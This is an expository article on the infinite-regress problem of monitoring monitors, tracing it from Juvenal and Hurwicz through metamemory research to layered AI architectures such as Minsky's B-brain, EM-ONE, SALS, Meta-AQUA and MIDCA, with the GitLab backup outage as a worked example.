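# The regress problem of monitoring the monitor in layered AI architectures

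## The regress argument and the ways to stop it

The regress problem of monitoring arises in systems that check their own work. The part that does the checking can fail like any other, so it seems to need its own checker, which needs another, and so on without end. In artificial intelligence, the problem arises mainly in layered architectures, where one layer of a program handles an outside task, such as planning a route or making sense of a story, and another layer inspects how the program did it. Their designers have to decide where the layers stop and why anyone should trust the last one. Companies that use AI models to check the work of other AI models now face the same question.

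The worry is older than computers. Philosophers of mind call it the homunculus problem. If a person sees because a little man in the head looks at an inner screen, the little man needs eyes and an inner screen too. Its political form is the Roman satirist Juvenal's question, "who will guard the guards?", which the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) took as the theme of his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Juvenal was mocking husbands who put their wives under guard, since the guards were no more trustworthy than the wives. Some five centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *The Republic* called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz sided with neither. He remarked that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available" and granted that guards of guards lead to a regress.

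### Object level and meta-level

Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychology of memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) splits mental processing into two levels to describe how people judge and steer their own learning. The object level does the task, such as memorising a word pair or searching memory for the capital of Finland. The meta-level monitors and controls that processing. In monitoring, information from the object level updates the meta-level's model of how the processing is going. In control, the meta-level starts, continues, changes or stops a process at the object level.

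The meta-level contains a working model of the object level, but the object level contains no model of the meta-level. Two department chairmen who discuss their departments exchange information, but without this asymmetry neither is meta-level to the other. Monitoring can also occur without control. Nelson and Narens mention a spy-like mechanism that gathers information but can change nothing. From here on, a monitor is any component that observes another component's processing to detect faults, whether or not it can correct them.

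Nelson and Narens noted that their scheme extends to more than two levels, but they did not develop the extension because they did not need it. A third level would be hard to add because it would need a model of the meta-level, which already contains a model. Researchers still use the two-level version. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, turned it into algorithms for language models. They argue that many reasoning systems generate an answer and then verify it, with no component that judges the difficulty of the task before the model commits to an approach. Their proposal adds one, though they have not tested it.

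The same parts appear in everyday software, such as the database backup at GitLab, a company that stores other people's program code. The object level was a program that worked on the data, copying the main database once a day. The monitor was an alert routine that tracked the copying and emailed the staff when it failed. It was a monitor without control, because a person had to read the email and act.

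On January 31, 2017, a GitLab engineer ran a delete command on the wrong server. GitLab (2017) reported the next day that only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained by the time he stopped it, and that the regular backups appeared to be files of a few bytes. Nobody had received a warning that the backups were failing. According to Vivian Voss's account, the alert routine had sent its emails, but the receiving end had silently rejected them for months after an unrelated change to the company's email settings. Nobody noticed, because a day without a failure email looked the same as a day with a good backup. An engineer happened to have made a separate copy for another purpose six hours before the accident, which limited the damage. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) estimates that the loss still affected roughly 5,000 projects and 5,000 comments.

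The object level failed, the monitor detected the failure, and the channel that carried its warning was also broken. The natural repair is to add another monitor that checks whether warnings get through. The developers of Prometheus, a free program for monitoring servers, advise their users to do this. They call it metamonitoring, which means setting alerts on the servers that produce and deliver the other alerts. This leaves the question of what checks the metamonitoring.

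### The argument in three premises

Stated carefully, the regress rests on three assumptions about a system.

1. Coverage: every component has at least one monitor.
2. No loops: a chain that runs from a component to its monitor, then to that monitor's monitor, and so on, never returns to its start. In particular, nothing monitors itself.
3. Finiteness: the system has a finite number of components.

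Each sounds reasonable alone. Together they contradict each other, and the proof takes three lines.

1. Start at any component, step to one of its monitors, then to one of that monitor's monitors, and keep going.
2. No component turns up twice, because a repeat would be a chain that had returned to its start.
3. In a system of *n* components the walk therefore visits at most *n* of them and ends, and it can end only at a component without a monitor, which contradicts coverage.

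The proof does not depend on what the monitors are or how well they work, so it applies to both palace guards and neural networks. It also shows why adding another monitor does not help. In the GitLab case, the walk goes from the backup program to the alert routine and stops. If a program were added to test whether the emails arrive, the walk would stop one step later, at that program.

Any two of the premises can hold together. A finite chain can avoid loops if its top member goes unmonitored. Two servers that monitor each other satisfy coverage and finiteness but form a loop. An infinite chain in which each system monitors the one before it satisfies coverage without a loop. The argument therefore shows that a designer must give up at least one premise, but not which one.

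An endless series is not a fault in itself, but it becomes an objection when there is a separate reason to believe that its members are finite in number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two cases. Every natural number has a successor and no number repeats, so there are infinitely many numbers, which bothers almost nobody. If every event has an earlier event as its cause, the same reasoning implies infinitely many past events. This does seem troubling, because physics gives independent grounds for thinking that past time is finite and perhaps that change has a smallest possible duration. For monitors, the separate reason is that a computer has finite memory and a company has a finite budget.

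The proof covers only the components on a list that someone has to draw up. GitLab's engineers would surely have listed the database and the backup program, but they would have been less likely to list the email settings, which someone elsewhere in the organisation changed for unrelated reasons. An unmonitored layer is anything the system relies on that nothing inside the system checks, including things the designer forgot to count, such as the mail route, the clock or the power supply. A system can therefore have unmonitored layers even if every component in its diagram has a monitor.

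### Giving up a premise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out philosophers' three standard replies to a regress: a foundation that needs no further support, a circle whose members support each other, or an endless series that one accepts. For monitoring, each reply means dropping one premise of the regress argument.

A fixed top layer gives up coverage, because the designer leaves the last component without a monitor and offers a reason to trust it. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* describes a version for server monitoring. The monitoring program sends a constant alert to an outside service, which notifies the staff if the alert stops. The outside service is the last component, and nothing inside the company checks it. Silence in this design signals a problem, whereas at GitLab it misled the staff into thinking all was well. If GitLab had sent a daily "all is well" email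 by the same route as its failure emails, that email would have stopped arriving once the rejections began, and somebody might have wondered why.

Most of the trustworthy top-level monitors Hurwicz describes are human. Voters can throw out an official who tolerates corrupt subordinates, and some judges have personal standards that rule out corruption. He calls such people intervenors and thinks they exist but are rare. In his reading, Plato's guardians were supposed to be intervenors, which is why guarding them seemed absurd. Hurwicz also gives a mechanical example, which can't be bribed but can rust. It is a parking-lot device that slashes the tyres of drivers who leave by an unauthorised exit.

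A circle of monitors keeps coverage and finiteness but allows loops. In Hurwicz's example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard is watched without a fourth. In software, two monitoring servers with alerts on each other form such a loop, and Kennedy and Sloman built an agent around monitors that watch and repair each other. The shortest loop is a component that monitors itself. Auguste Comte thought this was impossible for minds because, he argued, a thinker cannot think and observe itself thinking at the same moment. Programs are less constrained, since they can store a record of what they did and read it afterwards.

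An unending tower of monitors gives up the requirement that the number of levels be finite. No company can buy infinitely many servers, but a program might create each further level only when it is needed. The programming language 3-Lisp does roughly this to offer an endless tower of interpreters on a finite machine.

Even an endless tower of monitors would face an old objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with sugar. Anne borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. Anne has gained a bag and nobody has lost one, so the sugar has no source. Trust in monitors may have the same problem. If each monitor deserves trust only on condition that the next one does, an endless tower never meets the condition. The philosopher Ricki Bliss has answered, about chains of dependence in general, that each member of an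 endless chain is explained by the next, and that only the existence of the chain as a whole lacks an explanation. Her answer seems right as far as it goes. But applied to monitoring, it would show only that every component has a monitor, and would leave open whether any of the monitors are any good, which is what a user cares about.

### Coverage and adequacy

Coverage depends only on which components monitor which, so anyone with a complete list of the components and these monitoring relationships can verify it. Adequacy is the stronger property that, for every possible fault, some monitor detects it and attributes it to the right component. A system has full self-oversight if it achieves both without outside help. Coverage does not guarantee adequacy, for reasons that have little to do with the regress.

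A monitor can be inaccurate. In 1976 Nelson and Narens showed people pairs of numbers and words and asked them to judge which pairs they would later recognise. The judgments were highly consistent but barely predicted what people did recognise. For a while Nelson and Narens compared their subjects' self-knowledge to a fun-house mirror, which gives the same wrong image every time. They eventually concluded that people had not stored the items in long-term memory well enough to have anything to monitor. Similarly, when an AI system's repeated self-checks agree with each other, they may only be repeating the same distortion.

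A bad monitor does further damage when it has control. Nelson and Narens also report an experiment in which students had to study each item until they were sure of recalling it with 100% accuracy. The students then recalled 49%. Every part of the two-level model was present and connected, but the students stopped studying too early because they wrongly judged that they had learned the items.

Another problem is shared failure, a fault or blind spot that a monitor has in common with what it monitors or with other monitors. Hurwicz tells of an agency whose members took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to theirs. Everyone in that chain below the top had a supervisor, but the supervisors shared in the bribes and didn't report them. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation. Hurwicz's circle of three guards has the same weakness,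 because it satisfies coverage even if the guards split the treasure among themselves. He says that the circle succeeds if "watching" already implies success in producing truthful behaviour, but that condition assumes adequacy from the start.

Engineers try to reduce shared failure by separating the monitor from the systems it watches. PromLabs' *Meta-Monitoring Architecture* recommends a dedicated server to monitor the other monitoring servers, so that it is "less likely to suffer from the same problems". It can still share some failures with them. If it runs the same software it has the same bugs, and if it is in the same building it loses power at the same time.

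Mutual monitoring can also reveal a fault without showing where it is. Suppose two monitoring servers check each other and each reports that the other has stopped responding. The fault may lie in either server or in the cable between them, so a repair routine that acts on one of the reports could shut down a healthy machine. The watchdog alert travels the same path as real alerts, so it tests whether alerts get delivered, but it does not detect a rule that looks for the wrong symptom.

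### How existing architectures divide

*How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, by Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), provides the best available count of what designers have chosen. They reviewed computational metacognitive architectures, which are programs that imitate human thinking and also model their own processing. They found 5,689 records in 16 databases and kept 101 reports after eight months of screening. They included only architectures that store a time-ordered record of their own processing and use it to perform better, so the count excludes programs that monitor themselves from moment to moment and discard the results.

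Nolte and colleagues distinguish four arrangements, which map onto the premises as follows.

| Arrangement | Found in the review | Premise given up |
|---|---|---|
| One meta-level, separate from the object level | 54.1% | Coverage |
| A single level that monitors itself | Nearly a fifth | No loops |
| Several meta-levels in a stack | One system, SALS | Coverage |
| Parallel meta-levels that monitor each other | Three systems | No loops |

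More than half use Nelson and Narens's two levels and leave the meta-level unmonitored. Nolte and colleagues write that designers adopt this scheme "intentionally or not", which suggests that some of them never considered the regress. Designers who prefer a single level usually have considered it. They tend to argue, in Juvenal's manner, that if thinking about thinking needs its own module, then thinking about that needs another, so it is better to let the ordinary machinery handle all of it. There is also a practical reason to want a third level, because a meta-level uses computing time and something has to judge whether the gain in performance is worth that time. Nolte and colleagues also cite psychological evidence that people do monitor their own monitoring.

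The review's diagram of a stack shows levels that may continue indefinitely, but none of the architectures in the review has endless levels. SALS has five layers, and its top layer is unmonitored, just as in a two-level design.

These figures are less precise than the decimal point implies. Few of the architectures' designers state which arrangement they follow, so one member of the review team, "Screener A", sorted them by comparing each with the four drawings. The review treats one family of programs, BICA, as single-level because it runs thinking and self-examination through the same component, but BICA keeps the information for each in a separate place, and another reader might have classed it differently. The review is also inconsistent about the total. The abstract counts 36 architectures, while the body counts 37, of which 28 have names and 9 do not. The 54.1% matches 20 of 37, and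 no whole number out of 36 gives that share. Out of 37, "nearly a fifth" would be seven. Adding SALS and the three mutual designs makes 31, which leaves about six architectures without a clear place in the scheme.

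## Minsky's B-brain and the five-layer SALS system

SALS, the only stack of several meta-levels that Nolte and colleagues found, descends from *B-Brains*, a very short section (6.4) of *The Society of Mind* (1986) by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. It describes a brain in two parts, one of which watches the other. Push Singh and Bo Morgan later built programs based on this design as doctoral researchers at MIT. Minsky supervised Singh's thesis and was a reader of Morgan's.

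### The A-brain and the B-brain

The A-brain's inputs and outputs connect to the outside world, so it can sense and act on that world. The B-brain connects only to the A-brain, receiving its inputs from A and sending its outputs back to A. A is the object level, and B monitors and controls it.

B looks for patterns in A's activity and reacts to them. If A seems to repeat itself, B makes it stop and do something else. If A seems confused, B inhibits the confused activity. B moves A to a higher-level view when A is lost in detail, and back to the details when A is too vague. B can also make A remember an activity that B rates as good, and supervise how A learns.

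None of this requires B to know what A is trying to do. Minsky compares B to a management consultant, who can judge a client's strategy without understanding the client's profession. This is a large part of the design's appeal, because a checker that looks only for loops and confusion can be small and work on any task. If it had to understand every task as well as A does, it would have to be about as complicated as A, and probably about as unreliable.

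The drawback is that B can raise false alarms. Minsky gives the example of adding a long column of numbers, where A adds one number after another to a running total, perhaps fifty times. B may mistake this repetition for a loop and interrupt a calculation that was going well. Minsky suggests that a person in this state would have trouble concentrating and complain of being bored.

Adding differs from being stuck because the adder gets closer to the bottom of the column. To detect this progress, B would need to know that the column has a bottom and that A is supposed to reach it, which is knowledge of the task. A programmer could give B a rule such as "ignore repetition while the number of remaining items is falling", but would then have to define "item" for every task A might take up.

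The opposite error, in which B misses a real mistake, is worse. Suppose A adds up the wrong column without hesitation. A shows no sign of confusion and repeats itself no more than it would with the right column, so nothing triggers B to step in. B satisfies coverage for A by giving it a monitor, but falls far short of adequacy.

Minsky writes that there is "no reason to stop with only two levels", because a C-brain could watch the B-brain, and so on. He doesn't say where the series should end. In the addition example, a C-brain might help a little, since it could detect that B keeps interrupting A to no effect, and hold B back. But C sees only B, so it is one step further from the column of numbers. It would have trouble distinguishing needless interruptions from those that occur because A really does keep getting stuck.

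Minsky also says that if A and B watch each other too closely, "the entire system might become unstable". He gives no mechanism, but this could happen if A treated every interruption as a fault and restarted the addition. B would then detect more repetition and interrupt again, and the sum would never get finished. The three-premise argument leaves this problem out because it deals only with which component watches which. Instability comes from how the components respond to what they detect, so a circle of monitors can satisfy coverage and still be unusable.

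### Self-models and the layers of *The Emotion Machine*

To control A well, B needs some description of how A works. Minsky had written about such descriptions two decades earlier in *Matter, Mind, and Models* (1965), which Singh (2005) quotes in *EM-ONE*. Minsky expected any highly intelligent creature to have a special model of its own problem solving. He reasoned that a machine has to represent its own goals and resources to plan how to break a problem into parts and divide its effort among them. He doubted that a designer could usefully merge this model with the one that describes simple objects in the outside world, which is an argument for keeping the meta-level separate.

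Forty years later, Minsky (2005) argued against a single self-model in *The Self*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*. The chapter starts from the homunculus problem. He thinks people like the idea of one inner Self partly because it lets them stop asking hard questions. If someone asks how vision works, they can answer that the Self looks out through the eyes. In his account, a person has many partial self-models and switches among them, as a driver switches among ways of thinking about a car that won't start. A stuck key calls for thinking about mechanical parts, a missing spark about circuits, and an empty tank about fuel. A single self-model that covered everything would be too complex to use, though each partial one gives wrong answers to some questions.

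This gets rid of the little man, but something still has to do his job of choosing the model, and it may choose badly. Minsky also says that people's models of their friends are often better than their models of themselves. If he is right, that supports monitoring from outside.

*The Emotion Machine* also divides thinking into layers. Singh's version has six, and one of Minsky's examples illustrates what most of them do. Joan is crossing the street to deliver a report when she hears a car. She sprints across, and later remembers her injured knee and wonders what her friends would have thought of her if it had failed.

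- The reactive layer produces quick responses, such as turning her head at the sound.
- The deliberative layer reasons about situations and actions, such as whether to cross or retreat.
- The reflective layer examines that reasoning, as when Joan judges her decision impulsive.
- The self-reflective layer uses broader models of what she can do and what she knows.
- The self-conscious layer compares her with other people and considers their opinion of her.
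- The self-ideals layer checks her conduct against her values.

Each layer responds to problems in the layers beneath it, except the reactive layer, which responds to the outside world. Singh stacks the layers this way because designers can rarely guarantee that any one layer works perfectly, so they add a higher layer to cope with its limitations. This is a good reason, but it applies just as well to the highest layer, so designers can't use it to decide when to stop adding layers.

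### EM-ONE

Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, reported that there had been few attempts to implement much of Minsky's theory, despite the popularity of Minsky's book. He blamed this partly on the book, which presents the theory in fragments and scatters the mechanical details through the text. Singh's own program, EM-ONE, followed two years later. It implements the reactive, deliberative and reflective layers and borrows some of its design from the philosopher Aaron Sloman's layered architecture. EM-ONE controls two simulated one-armed robots, Green and Pink, as they build a table together.

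EM-ONE is made of critics, which are small procedures that each recognise one type of problem and respond to it. Reactive critics propose physical actions. Deliberative critics predict the results by analogy with a library of stored stories about similar situations. Reflective critics look for mistakes in the predictions, using a trace that lists which critic called which and what each one asserted or withdrew. (Two other programs, Meta-AQUA and MIDCA, give all their levels a common record of this kind.)

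The meta-managerial critics, or metacritics, are at the top. On every cycle they check the outside situation and the progress so far, and choose which of the other critics to run. If there are several possible actions, a metacritic may activate the critics that reject actions with bad consequences. If an action has had an unexpected result, another metacritic activates the reflective critics.

Green's first attempt to attach a table leg fails because it has only one arm and needs help to get the leg under the table. Singh wrote a four-step repair procedure for failures of this type.

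1. A metacritic detects that the result differs from the prediction and calls a reflective critic.
2. The reflective critic finds a stored story in which the action works only if some precondition holds.
3. It searches the trace and finds that no deliberative critic used that story when making the prediction.
4. It edits the metacritic that was in charge of the prediction, so that next time the program checks the precondition first.

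The fourth step gives the top of EM-ONE some monitoring. Metacritics switch on reflective critics, and reflective critics repair metacritics, forming a loop. But a reflective critic runs only when a metacritic calls it. If the metacritic that should have detected the surprise is faulty, the reflective critic never starts and the fault remains.

The program that runs the critics and writes the trace is also an unmonitored layer. *A Substrate for Accountable Layered Systems* (Morgan, 2013) points out a related gap in EM-ONE, which lets programmers put ordinary code inside a critic but doesn't record in the trace what that code does.

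A reflective critic can also misidentify the cause of a failure, since it only makes a plausible guess. In the table scenario, Pink sees Green holding a stick next to a half-built table, infers that Green is taking the table apart, and starts to remove a leg. EM-ONE correctly traces this misunderstanding to Green's assumption that Pink already knew the plan, although Pink hadn't seen the first attempt. Green then tries again with Pink watching, and Pink lifts the table. Singh concedes in a footnote, however, that reflective critics sometimes pick out failures that nobody could have done much about.

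He demonstrated EM-ONE in detail on this one scenario. He suggested that switching the upper layers on and off would show how much they improve performance, but he left that experiment for future work.

### What each layer of SALS watches and changes

Morgan designed SALS, the Substrate for Accountable Layered Systems, to overcome several of EM-ONE's limits. EM-ONE runs one critic at a time and can't learn from experience how its actions turn out. In SALS the layers run in parallel and learn from their own failures. SALS operates in a simulated world with a robot gripper above a table of cubes and pyramids.

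The layers in SALS differ a little from Singh's. SALS splits the reactive layer into a built-in part and a learned part, and it leaves out the self-reflective layer and everything above it. Its fifth layer, the super-reflective one, is a second reflective layer on top of the first.

| Layer | What it watches | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in reactive | Changes in the simulated world | The gripper's movements |
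| Learned reactive | The built-in layer's picture of the blocks | Which built-in movement commands run |
| Deliberative | The learned layer's record of the blocks, and which of its procedures ran | Which of those procedures run, such as "grab" or "move left" |
| Reflective | The deliberative layer's goals, plans and failures | Which plan the deliberative layer considers, imagines or executes |
| Super-reflective | The reflective layer's goals, plans and failures | Which plan the reflective layer considers, imagines or executes |

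The built-in layer can't detect whether its commands work. It sends "start moving left" and receives no feedback, like someone applying a voltage to a motor without checking that it turns. A higher layer has to detect the failure by comparing the command with what the gripper did.

The top three layers share one design, which Morgan calls a planning layer. Each has a library of plans that a person has written in simple English, about a hundred in all. A planning layer picks a plan, predicts its effect on the layer below, runs it if the prediction looks good, and compares the result with the prediction.

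References between layers run only downward. Reflective knowledge can refer to deliberative plans, and deliberative knowledge can refer to blocks, but a statement about blocks can never refer to a plan. Lower layers influence higher ones only by passing up results, failures and a stream of changes. This strict order lets SALS avoid the close mutual monitoring that Minsky thought might be unstable. It also means that the top layer has no monitor above it.

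SALS improves on the B-brain in that its reflective layer can read the deliberative layer's goals directly, whereas B might have no information about A's goals. However, the reflective layer reads them only as labels, so it can detect that "a cube to be on a pyramid" is a current goal and that a plan for it has failed, but it contains no information about slopes or falling blocks.

### A run with a cube and a pyramid

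In Morgan's extended example, the deliberative layer's goal is to have one block on top of another, and the reflective layer's goal is to keep the deliberative layer from focusing on plans that have failed.

1. The reflective layer considers its newest plan, which is to search the deliberative plans starting from the most recent. It predicts no failures and starts the search.
2. The search turns up "stack a cube on a pyramid". The deliberative layer predicts that the cube will stay on the pyramid and executes the plan.
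3. The cube slides off onto the table. The deliberative layer records a failure and learns that a block dropped on a pyramid ends up on the table.
4. The reflective layer had predicted that no plan would fail, so its prediction was wrong too. It learns that searching from the newest plan, with these goals, leads to a failure.
5. On the second attempt the reflective layer predicts that the same search would fail again. It switches to a plan that searches from the oldest deliberative plan.
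6. This search turns up "stack a pyramid on a cube", which works.

Both layers learn using a version space. The program tracks all the simple rules that fit its experience so far, from the most general to the most specific, and each new result eliminates some of them. In one of Morgan's small demonstrations, the program receives a blue cube as a positive example and a blue pyramid as a negative one. It infers that the shape must be a cube but leaves open whether the colour matters.

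The run shows that two layers can learn different things from one failure. The value of the second lesson is less clear, since Morgan grants that the deliberative layer would eventually have found the right plan alone by working through its list. He argues that reflective learning is worthwhile when acting takes many resources and thinking takes few, because it lets the system learn which planning method suits which type of goal.

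But the lesson in step 4 was probably out of date as soon as the reflective layer learned it. By then the deliberative layer had corrected its mistake about pyramids. A second search from the newest plan would have reached "stack a cube on a pyramid", predicted the fall, and moved on to the next plan without touching a block. The reflective layer therefore avoided a search method that no longer had the fault. It had attributed the failure to the order of the search instead of to an error about falling blocks. It could hardly have done otherwise, since its rules cover only the deliberative layer's actions. Adequacy requires a monitor to identify the faulty component, but this monitor couldn't represent that component's subject matter.

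The layers also have blind spots in common. A planning layer can detect only two kinds of pattern in the layer below: a relation between two objects with one property each, or two properties of a single object. SALS therefore can't represent a stack of three blocks as one goal, and either a user or the reflective layer has to split it into two. The deliberative, reflective and super-reflective layers all have this restriction, and any added layer of the same design would too, so they could all miss a fault that appears only in a more complex pattern. Morgan considers the restriction temporary and outlines a way to remove it.

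Another weakness is that the reflective layer gets information about failures only from the layer below. If the built-in layer wrongly reported that the cube was on the pyramid, the deliberative layer would record a success, and so would every layer above it.

### The tracing language and a second regress

The higher layers depend on records of what the layers below them did. SALS gets these records from its programming language, which Morgan had presented in 2009 as Funk2. It resembles Lisp, a language in which programs can read and edit other programs as data. Every item in memory is labeled with the task that created it. A monitoring task can subscribe to another task's activity and receive an event whenever that task changes something. "Accountable" in the system's name refers to this ability to trace a result to the procedure that produced it.

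A regress can also arise here. If a monitoring task received events about everything, including itself, handling each event would mean writing to memory, which would create another event for the task to handle, until the machine did nothing else. Morgan's language prevents this by letting a task subscribe to another task's events without receiving its own. Otherwise, he writes, the result would be "an infinite regress, halting the system".

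Any task can therefore have a monitor, including a task that reads other tasks' records, but the monitor has to be a separate task. To save time, the system creates events for an object only if some task subscribes to them. To save memory, it deletes events once every current subscriber has read them. If someone attaches a monitor after a fault has appeared, the record of how the fault began may therefore be gone.

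Learning also lags behind action. Plans run at full speed while slower learning tasks work through the stream of events, so a layer's picture of the one below is out of date. Morgan chose this deliberately and says activity usually comes in bursts, with pauses that let the learning catch up. The delay matters more for a monitor meant to stop a bad action than for one that only learns from it afterwards.

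The virtual machine underneath all the layers runs the language and produces the events. SALS relies on more than 150,000 lines of C and another 30,000 lines in its own language. The layers can read the events, but none checks that the machine reports them correctly. A bug that dropped some events would distort the information in every layer at once.

### What Morgan tested, and why the layers stop at five

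The thesis mainly tests how much computation the layers require. Morgan measured how much information each planning layer takes in, how long each takes to interpret a plan, and how much faster the system runs on several processors. He reports that computing time grows moderately with each added reflective layer, though he calls the growth linear in one place and less than linear in another. He also ran the system on 32 processors of a supercomputer, but most of his examples come from an ordinary desktop machine.

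None of this measures whether a fourth or fifth layer makes the system better at stacking blocks or any other task. Morgan says that SALS has no objective measure of performance. The problem is common in the field, and Nolte and colleagues found a persistent lack of shared benchmarks. The case for the upper layers therefore rests on the worked example and on the argument that a system with more layers can learn more from each failure.

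No component inside SALS checks the super-reflective layer. It is a complete planning layer that makes predictions about the reflective layer and learns when they are wrong, but no other layer reads its goals, plans or failures. Only the person who writes its plans checks them.

Morgan added the fifth, super-reflective layer because it made the reflective layer easier to program, not to guard against errors in the reflective layer. In SALS, super-reflective plans carry out the reflective layer's planning when they run. The question then is what carries out the super-reflective planning in turn. In the worked example, the super-reflective layer is already running a plan when the story begins.

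He gives no argument that the fifth layer is more trustworthy than the others, or that errors matter less there. His examples of learning need only the deliberative and reflective layers, and each further layer takes more computing time. He says the construction could be repeated for any number of layers, and he sees further super-reflective layers as a route to the self-reflective and self-conscious layers he left for future work.

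## Meta-AQUA and MIDCA: one record of reasoning that every level reads

In SALS, each layer gets its information from the layer directly below it, so every new layer needs its own connection to the one it watches. Other designs connect the levels through a trace, a stored record of the system's own reasoning steps. The object level adds to the trace as it works, and any monitor can read it. For this to work, according to *Metareasoning*, a manifesto for research on programs that reason about their own reasoning, the program has to store the mental states and decisions that led to a result as well as the result itself.

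The two main examples come from the computer scientist Michael Cox and his collaborators. Meta-AQUA reads simple stories and explains why the characters act as they do. The later MIDCA (Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture) makes and carries out plans in small simulated worlds. *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* (Cox, Oates and Perlis, 2011) first outlined MIDCA, with a single memory of past episodes that both the object level and the meta-level could read.

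### What the traces hold

Meta-AQUA's trace is a graph whose nodes are mental states and mental processes. An "enables" link runs from a state to a process that depends on it, a "results" link runs from a process to the state it produces, and an "initiates" link runs from one state to another. Nolte and colleagues give an example about forgetting to fill up a car:

"Run out of gas" (state) → enables → "Infer" (process) → results in → "Should have filled up with gas when tank low" (state)

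The links show that the car's stopping led to the inference, and a monitor needs that information to trace a wrong conclusion to its source. A plain list of events would show only that the inference came after the car stopped.

*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) uses a story in which Elvis is bored and Lynn hits a ball to him. If the program's memory contains only one reason for hitting things, which is to hurt them, the program predicts that Lynn wants to hurt the ball, and the rest of the story contradicts this. The trace then holds the goal and context that started the reasoning, the process that produced the prediction, the prediction, the actual outcome, and the comparison showing that the prediction and outcome did not match.

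Forgetting is harder to record, because a failed search of memory produces nothing. GitLab's staff had a similar problem when the absence of a warning looked the same as a good backup. Cox and Ram distinguish everything the program has stored from what it is currently using, so they can mark an item as missing from current use whether or not it is somewhere in storage. The trace then contains an entry for the missing item, which a monitor can find.

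MIDCA's trace is simpler. It alternates mental states (*s*) with mental actions (*a*):

*s*₀, *a*₁, *s*₁, *a*₂, *s*₂, …, *a*ₙ, *s*ₙ

Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Metacognition*, define each state as a list of seven items: the current goal, the list of waiting goals, the current plan, the model of the world, any discrepancies detected, any explanations found, and the last action taken in the world. They define eight mental actions: perceive, detect discrepancies, explain, insert a goal, evaluate, intend, plan and act.

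A monitor can check any mental action by comparing the states before and after it. For example, there should be a current goal before planning and a plan afterwards. If the place for the plan is still empty, something went wrong during planning.

### The same procedure at both levels

MIDCA's object level repeats six phases: perceive, interpret, evaluate, intend, plan and act. Its meta-level has six corresponding phases: monitor, interpret, evaluate, intend, plan and control. The meta-level monitors the newest segment of the trace instead of perceiving the outside world, and its control phase changes the object level. After every object-level phase, the object level waits while the meta-level runs a full cycle.

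Cox and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated gardener that has to remove invasive plants and preserve native ones.

1. The gardener sprays an invasive plant, and a native plant in the next square dies too. Its description of spraying leaves out the effect on neighbouring squares.
2. The object level detects the loss but fails to explain it.
3. The meta-level reads the trace and finds a discrepancy before the "explain" action but no explanation after it.
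4. It retrieves a stored pattern that fits the case. The gardener sprayed and no other agent was nearby, so its description of spraying must be incomplete.
5. It sets itself the goal of correcting the description.

The check in step 3 tests only whether an explanation exists, not whether it is true. Cox and colleagues note that if the gardener had seen someone else spraying beside the native plant, it could have explained the loss, and the meta-level would have detected no problem. That is the right result if the other person killed the plant. But the check would also pass if the gardener blamed the other person for damage that its own spray had caused.

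Meta-AQUA also reuses its object-level method for explaining stories to explain its own failures. It explains a character's action by retrieving a stored explanation pattern and fitting it to the story, and explains its own failure by retrieving a stored failure pattern and fitting it to the trace. Cox and Ram can use the same basic algorithm for both because both types of pattern are graphs with the same three types of link.

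This makes a third level seem easy to add. Given a trace of the meta-level's work and patterns for the ways it can fail, the existing algorithm could examine that work without new machinery. Cox and Ram's definition allows for this, since under it a trace explains how the system reached an explanation of the world "(or itself)".

The drawback is that every level would have the same bugs, which could cause a shared failure like the one in SALS's planning layers. Suppose the retrieval step overlooks patterns stored under a certain type of label. It would miss the explanation a story needs, and it might also miss the failure pattern for "an explanation was in memory but the program didn't find it". A third level would search the same way and could miss that pattern again.

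Adequacy also depends on the library of failure patterns, which Cox and Ram say must cover the range of errors possible in the task. They concede that no general solution exists for tracing a failure to its cause. Their table of failure types includes a case where the program had no expectation and no outcome appeared. They mark it as offering nothing to learn from, which is fair because there is nothing to compare. A fault that stops the program from forming an expectation when there is no visible result would therefore go unnoticed, even with a perfect trace.

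### Who writes the record, and whose steps are in it

A trace is useful to a monitor only if the system records it correctly, and it can extend the chain of monitors only if it includes the monitors' own steps. The CARINA and Soar architectures handle traces differently from Meta-AQUA and MIDCA. CARINA has separate meta-level cycles for reasoning and for memory. Soar's memory of past episodes also serves as a trace.

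| System | What produces the record | Whether the meta-level's steps are in it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-AQUA | The story-reading part, as it runs | The format allows it, but the trace covers story reading |
| MIDCA | The program, as each object-level phase runs | No |
| CARINA | Each task gives off data, and a meta-level function compiles them | In a console log for people to read |
| Soar | An automatic process that saves working memory | It omits the act of looking back at old episodes |

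In MIDCA, all eight mental actions belong to the object level, so the trace has no term for any meta-level action. If the meta-level retrieves the wrong pattern in step 4 of the gardening example, the trace doesn't show the error. Like many two-level designs, MIDCA therefore leaves the meta-level unmonitored.

Mistakes at that level can do serious harm because the meta-level also has control. In experiments with Meta-AQUA, Cox and Ram found that applying its repairs in an arbitrary order could leave it performing worse than if it had learned nothing. They give an example of two harmless-looking repairs. One deletes items in memory whose confidence rating is at or below a threshold, and the other raises the ratings of certain items. If the deletion runs first, the program loses items that the other repair would have saved. Meta-AQUA plans the order of its repairs to avoid such clashes, which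 makes it dependent on the planner.

In *The Double Metareasoning Cycle in the CARINA Metacognitive Architecture*, Caro, Madera-Doval and colleagues argue that earlier systems neglected memory. They tested CARINA on a program that reads Spanish answers about community problems and matches them to the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals. The test used answers from 15 students and a network of about 300 concepts. One student used the word "ratero" (thief), which was not linked to any goal. One of CARINA's two cycles registered a reasoning failure and the other a memory failure, and CARINA identified the memory failure as the cause of the reasoning failure. It then searched more deeply, through synonyms, and found one linked to Goal 16, on peace, justice and strong institutions.

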